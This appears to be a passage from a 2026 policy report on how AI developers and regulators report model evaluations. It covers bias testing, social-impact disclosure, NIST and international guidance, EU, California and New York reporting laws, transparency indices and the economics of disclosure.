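- Evaluators should test for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and report results separately for each protected group.
- They should document whether their chosen benchmarks can detect discrimination in the sector concerned.
- Discriminatory outputs should count as a type of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess.
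- Evaluators should combine automated benchmarks with human review, attack testing and field tests, and keep monitoring the system after release.
- NIST should help fund public benchmarks for these sectors, including tests for patterns that resemble historical redlining.

The request for human review arose because NFHA's automated scoring had missed hallucinations and broken prompt templates, which people found when they read the raw data. Broken templates are a particular problem in bias tests because if the buyer's race never reaches the model, the model will appear to treat everyone equally.

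NIST's guidance is voluntary, so calling a practice mandatory would not by itself make it binding. The signatories were also more specific about what to test than about how to report the results. They asked for results by group but not for sample sizes, margins of error or refusal counts, and a table of results can mislead without them.

In the Leadership Conference's *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025), a coalition of civil rights groups asked NIST to mandate tests for bias and disparate impact by race, gender, disability and age. Civil rights groups commented again in October 2026, after NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on a broader draft. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letters* page, eight organisations asked for more guidance on defining what an evaluation measures. They also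 wanted the people a system affects to help interpret the findings and decide what counts as acceptable.

### What developers report about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), from the EvalEval Coalition, surveys 186 reports that developers published with their models, along with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It scores each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A 0 means the report contains nothing on the topic, a 1 means a vague mention, a 2 means a concrete result with little detail about the method, and a 3 means enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

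| Topic | Release reports with nothing | Average score, 2022 | Average score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour in data work and content moderation | 92% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.1 | 0.8 |

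The yearly averages combine the study's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models, which was 17 in 2022 and 47 in the first three quarters of 2025. The drop in environmental reporting is too large to dismiss, and a lack of methods is unlikely to explain it, since several developers used to report environmental impact. The trend for bias is less clear because the average fell to 0.3 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.1 in the third, based on only 11 models. Changes in which companies released models could also affect the averages, though Reuel and colleagues found declines within individual companies too. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample.

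Interviews with developers suggest that some of the decline is deliberate. One developer said that bias is "not a priority right now" and that the company plays it down because of the political climate.

Third-party sources scored an average of 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers, but this exaggerates the difference because of how Reuel and colleagues chose their sample. They found third-party studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was included because it covered bias, whereas they scored every developer's report on all seven topics. They argue more convincingly that outsiders can test a model for stereotypes but can't find out what its data workers earned. They found no third-party evaluations of labour.

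The study appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, but its searches ended in October 2025, and the coalition does not seem to have repeated the count. The evidence for 2026 is narrower. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that the only bias result in recent commercial releases is often accuracy on the stereotype benchmark BBQ.

### The ethics of running an evaluation

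Running an evaluation can also harm the people who work on it. People write test questions, grade answers, try to make models produce abuse, and take tests to provide human baselines. A report should state how many people did this work, how the evaluators recruited them, what they earned per hour, and whether they agreed to the later uses of their answers. If they had to read violent or hateful text, the report should also describe the support they received. Reuel and colleagues point to existing standards for such work, including the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles. These details also help readers interpret a score, because graders from one country may not recognise an insult from another.

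Reuel and colleagues disclose some of this about their own study. An ethics committee at the Weizenbaum Institute approved the interviews, the interviewees are anonymous, and 16 volunteers scored the reports. The coalition's later reporting framework, in *Evaluation Cards*, has an entry for human subjects and ethics at the design stage. But its online system mainly shows information that evaluators already tend to publish, which rarely includes details about human subjects and ethics.

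A report should give the licence for the test items and say whether they include personal data, because benchmarks may contain copyrighted exam questions, posts by people who never expected a researcher to read them, or conversations with a chatbot. Data rights can conflict with publishing instance-level data. Inventing the data, as Zollo and colleagues did for résumés, avoids this conflict, but invented applicants may be less varied than real ones.

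Environmental cost is easier to calculate when evaluators run the model on their own machines. The basic formula is

$$\text{emissions}=\text{power}\times\text{hours}\times\text{overhead}\times\text{carbon per unit of electricity}$$

A test that runs eight processors at 0.7 kilowatts each for 24 hours consumes about 161 kilowatt-hours if the data centre needs another 20% for cooling and other overheads. That produces about 65 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but only 8 on a very clean grid that emits 0.05. The location matters as much as the hardware, but one interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't reveal even a data centre's zip code. Evaluators who use a company's API know neither the location nor the hardware, but they can still report the number of requests and tokens so that others can estimate the emissions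 later.

One test usually takes few resources compared with training a model, so this field is most useful for very large or frequently repeated evaluations. It might also encourage evaluators to ask whether they need so many responses. Gan and colleagues came within two points of the full bias score on average using less than 0.3% of the responses.

### Objections to a reporting standard for bias

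If bias benchmarks don't measure bias, describing them in more detail may only make a meaningless number look respectable. Desai and colleagues provide good evidence for this worry. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. For a benchmark that claims to measure bias but may really measure reasoning, Desai and colleagues calculated

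$$D=\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{reasoning}}-\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{bias}}$$

where each term is the average strength of its rank correlation with the other benchmarks of that kind. BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A likely explanation is that some BBQ questions do have an answer in the text, so a model can score higher by reading more carefully without becoming less prejudiced.

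This is a strong argument against treating BBQ accuracy as proof of fairness, or requiring it as such in a standard, but a weaker one against reporting it. Readers can apply the finding only if a developer names the benchmark and the metric, because "scored 95% on bias" would not tell them whether it is relevant. A weak correlation also does not show which benchmark is at fault, since Desai and colleagues note that benchmarks for the same safety concept may define it in different but legitimate ways. Tests of a particular use, such as the housing audit, partly avoid the problem because the recommendation is itself the outcome that matters, but they cover a much narrower range of uses.

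The next objection is that someone has to make the political decision of which groups count and which differences are unfair, and a technical standard could present one side's answer as neutral. In the United States, even the concept of disparate impact is in dispute. *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule* (Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi, 2026) analyses comments on a federal proposal to rescind the housing department's disparate-impact regulations. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Research* page describes a separate change that narrowed the concept in lending rules. A draft clause for government contracts would require AI tools to be free of what it describes as ideology, including diversity, equity and inclusion. *Civil Rights Standards are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) argues that nobody could enforce this neutrality rule and that it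 might lead to models that break discrimination law.

A standard can avoid much of this dispute by requiring measurements without setting a passing score. Someone who rejects disparate impact as a legal doctrine can still accept that a model scored 92% for one group and 72% for another, and argue about what should follow. The choice of groups is harder to keep neutral. A fixed list will leave some people out, such as when a test covers only men and women, but a developer who can choose freely may omit the group its model serves worst. The least bad compromise seems to be a short required list based on local law, which developers can add to but must give a reason for each group they omit.

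The last worry is that developers will fill in ethics fields with phrases that sound responsible but commit them to nothing. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that publicising gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and many developers already write this way. A statement such as "we check for bias" earned only one point out of three in the Reuel study. The researchers also planned how to score reports that openly admitted to not running an evaluation, but found no such reports.

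A good reporting form would ask for numbers wherever possible, such as the number of refusals per group, because a box labelled "ethical considerations" is much easier to fill with boilerplate. It would also accept "not tested" as an answer. Small developers may struggle to test many groups in many languages, and a hospital or housing agency could see from their answers which tests it still has to run. A developer could still choose the attack prompts that make its model look best, which only preregistration or an outside test would discourage.

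## Official guidance and legal duties to report evaluations

Developers can ignore every template described so far, because the researchers and companies that wrote them have no power to enforce them. Some governments have published voluntary guidance for evaluators, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report some of their tests. The guidance applies to ordinary benchmark scores, but the laws are mostly about severe risks. A developer could therefore obey all three laws and still tell the public very little about how it got a score on a mathematics exam.

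### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

On January 30, 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft called AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks. In its announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre describes the guidance as voluntary and says it is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators. The draft has three stages:

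| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | Define what the evaluation is for; choose benchmarks that suit it |
| Running the evaluation | Design the protocol; write the code; run it and track results; look for bugs |
| Analysis and reporting | Analyse the results statistically; share details and data; qualify the claims |

NIST's guidance on the reporting stage begins with uncertainty. NIST distinguishes variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions, and covers this distinction in more depth in a later publication, AI 800-3. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in which an agent works. A confidence interval that is correct for the tested prompt can therefore be too narrow for a reader who plans to use a different one.

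According to Princeton University researchers' comment on the draft, NIST tells evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The reporting advice is worded cautiously, so an evaluator who considers publishing item-level results but decides against it has still followed it.

The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to take transcripts more seriously. They used a language model to check agents' transcripts from τ-bench, a customer service test, against a list of rules. For every model, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy scores did not reveal. A company choosing an agent to handle refunds would probably care more about that finding than about a two-point difference in accuracy.

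The last practice is to report qualified claims, which go no further than the evidence. For example, a report could say that a model answered 77% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly at high effort, without claiming that it reasons like a scientist. The Princeton researchers suggested further qualifications, such as whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

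The comment period closed on March 31, 2026. The draft still seems to be the current version, as the centre's news list on the NIST website showed no final one in early December. Commenters had asked for substantial changes. For example, NFHA and the other civil rights groups wanted the draft to also advise evaluators on what to do after finding that a system causes harm.

On November 24, the centre released draft guidance on another kind of test, which measures how much AI improves people's performance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" appears to stand for super intelligence, a term the centre now uses in its publications. The guidance could fill a gap left by STREAM, which has no criteria for uplift studies.

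### A documentation template where evaluation is optional

NIST is also working on model documentation more generally. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST plans to submit them to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. The basic model template requires only information that identifies the model. Evaluation is optional, so a document could conform to the template without any test results.

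The draft also includes a more detailed default profile, in which Amironesei and Dunietz recommend reporting evaluation methods, datasets, metrics and results. Third-party evaluations, disaggregated results and confidence intervals are optional. Making confidence intervals optional is a bit odd, given that AI 800-2 devotes a whole practice to statistical uncertainty. Amironesei and Dunietz defend the basic template's flexibility by pointing out that it has to suit every kind of AI model and organisation, and that anyone can write a stricter profile for a particular field.

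A rule in the default profile would solve a problem with BenchmarkCards by requiring developers who modify a dataset to link to the original dataset's documentation and list their changes. Under this rule, OpenAI would have linked to a description of ProtocolQA in its report on o3 and stated that the questions were now open-ended.

The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which creates a harder problem. Under this definition, filters that block harmful answers belong to a larger system, and Amironesei and Dunietz leave systems to future work because documentation practices for them are less mature. But people who test a model through a company's service are nearly always testing a system. If they test it with safeguards on or with a particular agent scaffold, the score reflects parts of the system that the template wasn't designed to document.

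### Ten governments on running a test

The most detailed international guidance comes from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its name and put more emphasis on measurement. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, says the network completed its first best practice document around the time of its July meeting in Seoul.

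The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It follows NIST's first two stages closely but has no equivalent of the third. It explicitly excludes interpreting results, along with red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and tests that need expert judgement.

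The document also excludes tests of agents, though the network says that many of its practices apply to them. Testing agents requires further guidance on scaffolds and on the isolated environments in which agents run. This is a serious gap in 2026, when many of the most important results, such as those on Zero Energy, come from agents. AISI says the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

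Within its narrow scope, the document is quite specific about records. Evaluators should keep complete logs of the tested model's answers and of the judge's grading. They should also record:

- the model version and the provider that served it
- the exact version of the evaluation code
- the prompts, generation settings and scoring rules
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
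- every setting they tried while preparing the test, including the ones they discarded

The last of these records would let a reader see whether a developer had tried 11 configurations and reported the best. But the network mostly advises evaluators to keep records and says much less about publishing them, so an evaluator could follow the advice and still release only a percentage.

The network also says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and generation settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. On this view, ARC Prize's two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra could both be legitimate, as long as readers know which one produced which score.

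Another recommendation is to choose prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test, plus a handful for initial experiments. This prevents evaluators from tailoring their prompts to the questions that count, but it makes scores on small benchmarks much noisier. If an evaluator keeps 50 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions for the final test and the model gets about 77% right, the standard error is

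$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times0.23}{50}}\approx0.060$$

or 6 percentage points, twice as large as with the full set. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large tuning share. A report should in any case state how many questions the final score is based on, because readers who assume 198 would think it far more precise than it is.

### The Canadian note on sharing and withholding

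A note by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, published by ISED, covers much of what the network's document leaves out. It recommends transparency by default, in proportion to a system's potential impact. At minimum, evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Most of the templates described earlier omit conflicts of interest, although readers of METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know about METR's agreement with OpenAI.

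The note gives a worked example of uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may not mean that the rival is better. Overlapping intervals can be misleading when both models answered the same questions, but here the conclusion holds even in the most favourable case. Suppose the rival got the same 83 questions right and four more. If the models were equally good, the chance that all four differences would favour the rival is

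$$0.5^4\approx6\%$$

which is still weak evidence from a single test.

The note recommends that evaluators withhold datasets with dangerous content, methods for attacking a model, and test items that could end up in training data. If they can't publish a dataset, they should explain how they created and validated it, and perhaps provide invented examples. The public should get enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may get sensitive details under suitable controls, and the developer may need a full account of the vulnerabilities to fix them.

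How much of a test to hide from developers is still an open question. Even if evaluators published only half the questions, a developer could use them to generate similar ones for training. The note concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large share to reduce this risk substantially. Withholding that many makes it harder for outsiders to check for bad questions, so someone independent needs to inspect the hidden ones.

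### What the EU asks for

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, document the results and reduce the risks. These duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that decide not to sign it, such as Meta, must show this some other way.

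Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market, although the office may accept an interim report and allow a short delay. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and describe the evaluation tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, and how the developer elicited the model's abilities. Where applicable, it compares the scores with human baselines, other versions of the model and other test settings.

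The Code also requires at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples let officials check some of the grading themselves. Suppose an LLM judge gets 10% of its grades wrong. The chance that at least one mistake appears among five random samples is

$$1-0.9^5\approx41\%$$

but with 30 samples it rises to about 96%. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but officials who want to check the judge should ask for more.

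An appendix to the Code sets three standards for the evaluations themselves, which the network's document also mentions:

- **Internal validity** means that a result is true within the test and not caused by a flaw in the method. OpenAI's protein test lacked it when a variable name revealed how many answers were correct.
- **External validity** means that the result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test. The Zero Energy result has limited external validity for companies with an active security team, because the simulated network had none.
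- **Reproducibility** means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. HELM's Entity-Matching test fell short when different software versions selected different questions.

Construct validity isn't on the list by name, though external validity covers part of it.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories have to publish a summary of the report only if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results.

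### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The reporting it requires is mainly for the public, unlike reporting under the EU Code. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure, so a developer that used $3\times10^{25}$ operations would have duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

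Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These larger developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks.

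SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose its prompts, harness, judge or number of test questions. The developer may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. STREAM would benefit from a similar explanation of redactions.

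New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the state amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it imposes no reporting duties as of December 2026. It differs from California's law mainly by creating an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, setting higher fines for repeat violations, and allowing 72 hours rather than 15 days to report serious safety incidents.

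| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who reports | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations; risk summaries only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, with thresholds like California's |
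| What about the method | Tasks, procedure, scoring, elicitation, baselines and at least five samples per test | Summaries of risk assessments and results; role of third parties | Similar summaries |
| To whom | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary | The public; regular summaries about internal use to the Office of Emergency Services | The public; the new state office |
| When to update | Before a significant change reaches the market; every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | With each new or substantially modified model; framework reviewed yearly | Similar to California |
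| What happens on failure | For breaching the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Large companies face much higher maximum fines in the EU than in California. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The EU fine is for breaking the Act, since the Code itself is voluntary. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

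### One biology score under three regimes

Suppose a large developer releases a model above all three thresholds in February 2027. The model scored 58% on a private test of 200 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, where 12 experts averaged 40%. An LLM judge graded the answers. The developer tried eight prompts and reported the best result. It concludes that the model is safe to release with extra safeguards.

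| Detail | EU report to the AI Office | EU public summary | Public reports in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's conclusion about risk | Yes | Yes, if a summary is necessary | Yes, in summary |
| The 58% score | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| The experts' 40% | Yes | No | No |
| The use of an LLM judge | Yes, as part of scoring | No | No |
| The eight prompts | Probably, as part of elicitation | No | No |
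| Sample questions and answers | At least five | No | No |
| Margin of error | Arguably, to show internal validity | No | No |

A developer might largely meet California's duty to summarise this test by writing "We assessed the model's biological capabilities and found that our safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level". Readers could check almost nothing in that sentence. Even officials at the AI Office might not learn about the other seven prompts if the developer described only the final setup and considered that a full account of its elicitation.

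Developers often publish more than this, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's biology tests, and SB 53 lets companies use a system card as their transparency report. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including those in voluntary disclosures. If the developer in the example published a score of 38% instead of 58%, it could be liable unless it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 may therefore do more to keep voluntary disclosures honest than to increase their number.

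Other kinds of tests mostly fall outside the duty to publish. If the same model scored 20 points lower for speakers of one dialect, neither state law would require the developer to disclose the gap, because it isn't a catastrophic risk. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other possible systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over which ones they identify. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to keep a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results, including coding or mathematics scores, and to give it to the AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it.

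### The confidential US federal framework

The US federal government appears to have a testing framework, but the public knows very little about it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes it as confidential and used to decide which frontier models companies can release. The article is more commentary than reporting, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it.

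In September 2026, the government released 132 pages of records from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, with nearly everything of substance redacted. Protect Democracy has put them online. According to Marcus, the pages show little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved. They don't show which tests the government uses, what results would cause concern, or what happens to a model that does badly. They also don't show whether the framework gives officials the power to stop a release, as Marcus's description suggests it does.

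The redactions may be proper, since US law allows agencies to withhold classified information, trade secrets and some internal deliberations. This was also only the first set of records. Protect Democracy said it would keep pressing for the framework itself and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

The best argument for keeping a government's tests confidential is that they may contain information that would help an attacker. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network might describe real weaknesses in such networks. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them. Companies may also be more candid with officials if they know that competitors and critics won't read their answers. The EU accepts some of this reasoning, since its AI Office receives far more information than the public does.

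Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that letting only a few powerful people know the criteria and justifications invites corruption and abuse, along with mistakes that more openness could prevent. There is good evidence for her point about mistakes, since outsiders could question OpenAI's virology format and Anthropic's budget for Claude Mythos 5.1 only because the companies had published them. Government testers make mistakes too, as the setup error in Zero Energy showed.

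These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because those for secrecy are mostly about the contents of tests and those against it are mostly about the rules for using them. The Canadian note's three categories of material to withhold don't include the purpose of a test or the decision it informs. A government could keep its questions and attack methods secret but publish the risks it tests for, the kind of result that would delay a release, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal.

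The exact threshold is the hardest case. If developers know that a score of 60% triggers a delay, they have a reason to put less effort into elicitation so that the model scores 58%. That is a real concern when the developer runs the test, but a much smaller one when government evaluators do their own elicitation. If the threshold is secret, however, and officials delay one company's model but approve a rival's, nobody outside the government can tell whether the second model was safer or its developer was better connected.

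## Why developers have not adopted a common standard

Developers differ widely in what they report about their tests where the law leaves the choice to them. Researchers have offered more than a dozen templates and tools, but most developers use their own formats, partly because of cost and partly because readers often fail to notice what a report leaves out.

### How far practice differs

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual index, is the broadest comparison of transparency at AI companies. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted a report on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two people scored each of the 1,300 entries separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost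 ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The indicators about testing show a steep drop between publishing a result and letting others check it:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test items | 0 |
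| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of whether the model's safeguards work | 3 |

The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had also submitted their own reports. Some information did disappear, however, such as AI21 Labs' training compute and energy use, which the company disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025.

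The home page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* still presents the December 2025 edition as current. That edition covers models such as o3 and Claude 4, so it is already dated. For instance, xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 with the first extensive model card for any Grok model.

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines how developers compare their models with others in technical reports on open-weight models. It covers 40 reports, drawn at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a Hugging Face code library. Developers reran the rival models under a single setup in only eight reports, and copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere in another 22. Eight reports included third-party evaluation. Four, all from before 2024, mentioned more than one training run.

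Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each supporting quotation existed, but no person has checked the coding. The sample goes back to 2020 and includes only two reports from 2026. It also excludes 80 model designs whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, so it probably makes open-weight developers look better than they are.

The largest companies copy scores too. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports Gemini's scores on a first attempt with default sampling, averaged over several trials for small benchmarks. It takes most rivals' scores from their own reports. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports scores at maximum effort, averaged over five trials, and also takes competitors' figures from their published cards. A table that ranks Gemini against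 Claude may therefore combine results from two different pipelines.

Copied numbers can also go out of date. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 19 days after publishing its system card, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. OpenAI also warns in the card that safety scores in its earlier cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones, since graders, datasets and policies change. Anthropic had to revise its card for Claude Mythos Preview after a day, partly to distinguish its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from the public one. These corrections are good practice, but they don't update numbers that others have already copied.

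Even finding the evaluation method can take work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card links to a separate web page for it. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. They found that companies often run different tests, and that the same benchmark may appear with different versions, tools or settings. To address this, they condensed each model onto a trading card. The ARC-AGI-3 entry on Free Systems' *Model Cards* site gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 99.9 without naming the harness, although the model scored 62.7 with the other harness.

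User demand doesn't explain which developers document more. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how deeply its card covered governance. Cards from the same developer resembled each other. *ES-Trace* (2026) found a similar pattern when it scored 26 cards on ethical sourcing, such as the treatment of data workers. It found no evidence for 55% of the entries, and scores differed mainly between model families.

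Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices matter more than outside pressure. IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but IBM may have less to lose by disclosing than other companies do. It estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total. The companies thought to use the most computing power for training disclose the least about it, and they probably have more valuable secrets to protect.

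### What readers make of silence

Economic theory predicts much more openness than developers have shown. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might voluntarily reveal even unflattering information. Their argument assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie, that disclosure is free, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

Suppose the quality of developers' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every developer is silent, readers assume each model is average, at 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. The developers who remain silent now average 25, so those above 25 disclose as well. This continues until only the developers with the worst models have nothing to gain by disclosing.

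Now suppose disclosure costs 10 points, in staff time or lost secrets. If developers below some quality $t$ stay silent, sceptical readers will value a silent developer at $t/2$. A developer exactly at $t$ does equally well either way, so

$$t-10=\frac{t}{2},\qquad t=20$$

and a fifth of developers stay silent. But if readers assume that a silent developer is average, the condition becomes

$$t-10=50,\qquad t=60$$

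and three-fifths stay silent, including some that are better than average. Real audiences are probably mixed. If a share $\lambda$ of readers is naive in this way and disclosure costs $c$, then

$$t=\frac{2(c+50\lambda)}{1+\lambda}$$

which gives the following shares of silent developers:

| Readers | Disclosure costs 10 | Disclosure is free |
|---|---|---|
| All sceptical | 20% | 0% |
| Half naive | 47% | 33% |
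| All naive | 60% | 50% |

Cheaper reporting eliminates silence only if readers are sceptical. With naive readers, half the developers stay silent even when disclosure costs nothing.

Laboratory evidence suggests that many people are too trusting when others withhold information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5, which that player could reveal truthfully or keep hidden. The first player earned more if a second player guessed high, while the second player earned more for guessing accurately. First players revealed high numbers and hid low ones, but many second players overestimated the hidden numbers. They became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round.

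Film audiences seem to make the same mistake. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 widely released films. Those that studios withheld from critics before release earned 20–30% more at the domestic box office than otherwise expected, apparently because some people didn't infer that the films were bad. Studios withheld only 7% of the films, so they may have overestimated how many people would make that inference.

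Companies that buy AI models may be more sceptical than filmgoers because they have more at stake and can hire experts. But they rarely learn what an omitted test would have shown, so they usually lack the feedback that helped participants in the laboratory.

Even sceptical readers can't be sure that a silent developer has a result to disclose, a problem the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose half of all developers never ran a particular test, and readers can't tell which half. A developer with a bad result can then hide among those with no result. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers who scored below about 41 will stay silent, even if disclosure is free and every reader is rational. A field on a reporting form that accepts "not tested" as an answer is therefore useful, because if the developers who didn't run the test say so, a blank becomes much more suspicious.

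The theory also treats quality as a single number, whereas developers can disclose selectively. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) observed that developers scored best on topics that were easier to report and helped to attract customers. Türkoğlu recognises the same incentive in a proposed rule that reports should include a statement when nobody has tested a claimed improvement. The statement takes almost no effort to write, but it makes the claim look weaker than a rival's equally untested one.

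### Staff time and competing templates

Reporting takes people away from other work, often just before a launch. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for reports and gave them four weeks, with extensions of up to two weeks. Seven took part, compared with 14 the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

Lack of time is a believable excuse for a small company, but less so for a large one. The system cards Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, and a company that can write that much could add a line naming the harness. Release dates are a more serious constraint. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week in September 2026, and the corrections to system cards suggest that companies finish some of this work in a hurry.

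A standard could ease the pressure by setting two deadlines. On the day of release, the developer would publish the model version, harness, effort level and number of trials, which readers need to interpret the headline score. It could publish item-level results and longer explanations a month later. The developer might never publish this second part, so the release-day report should include the due date for it.

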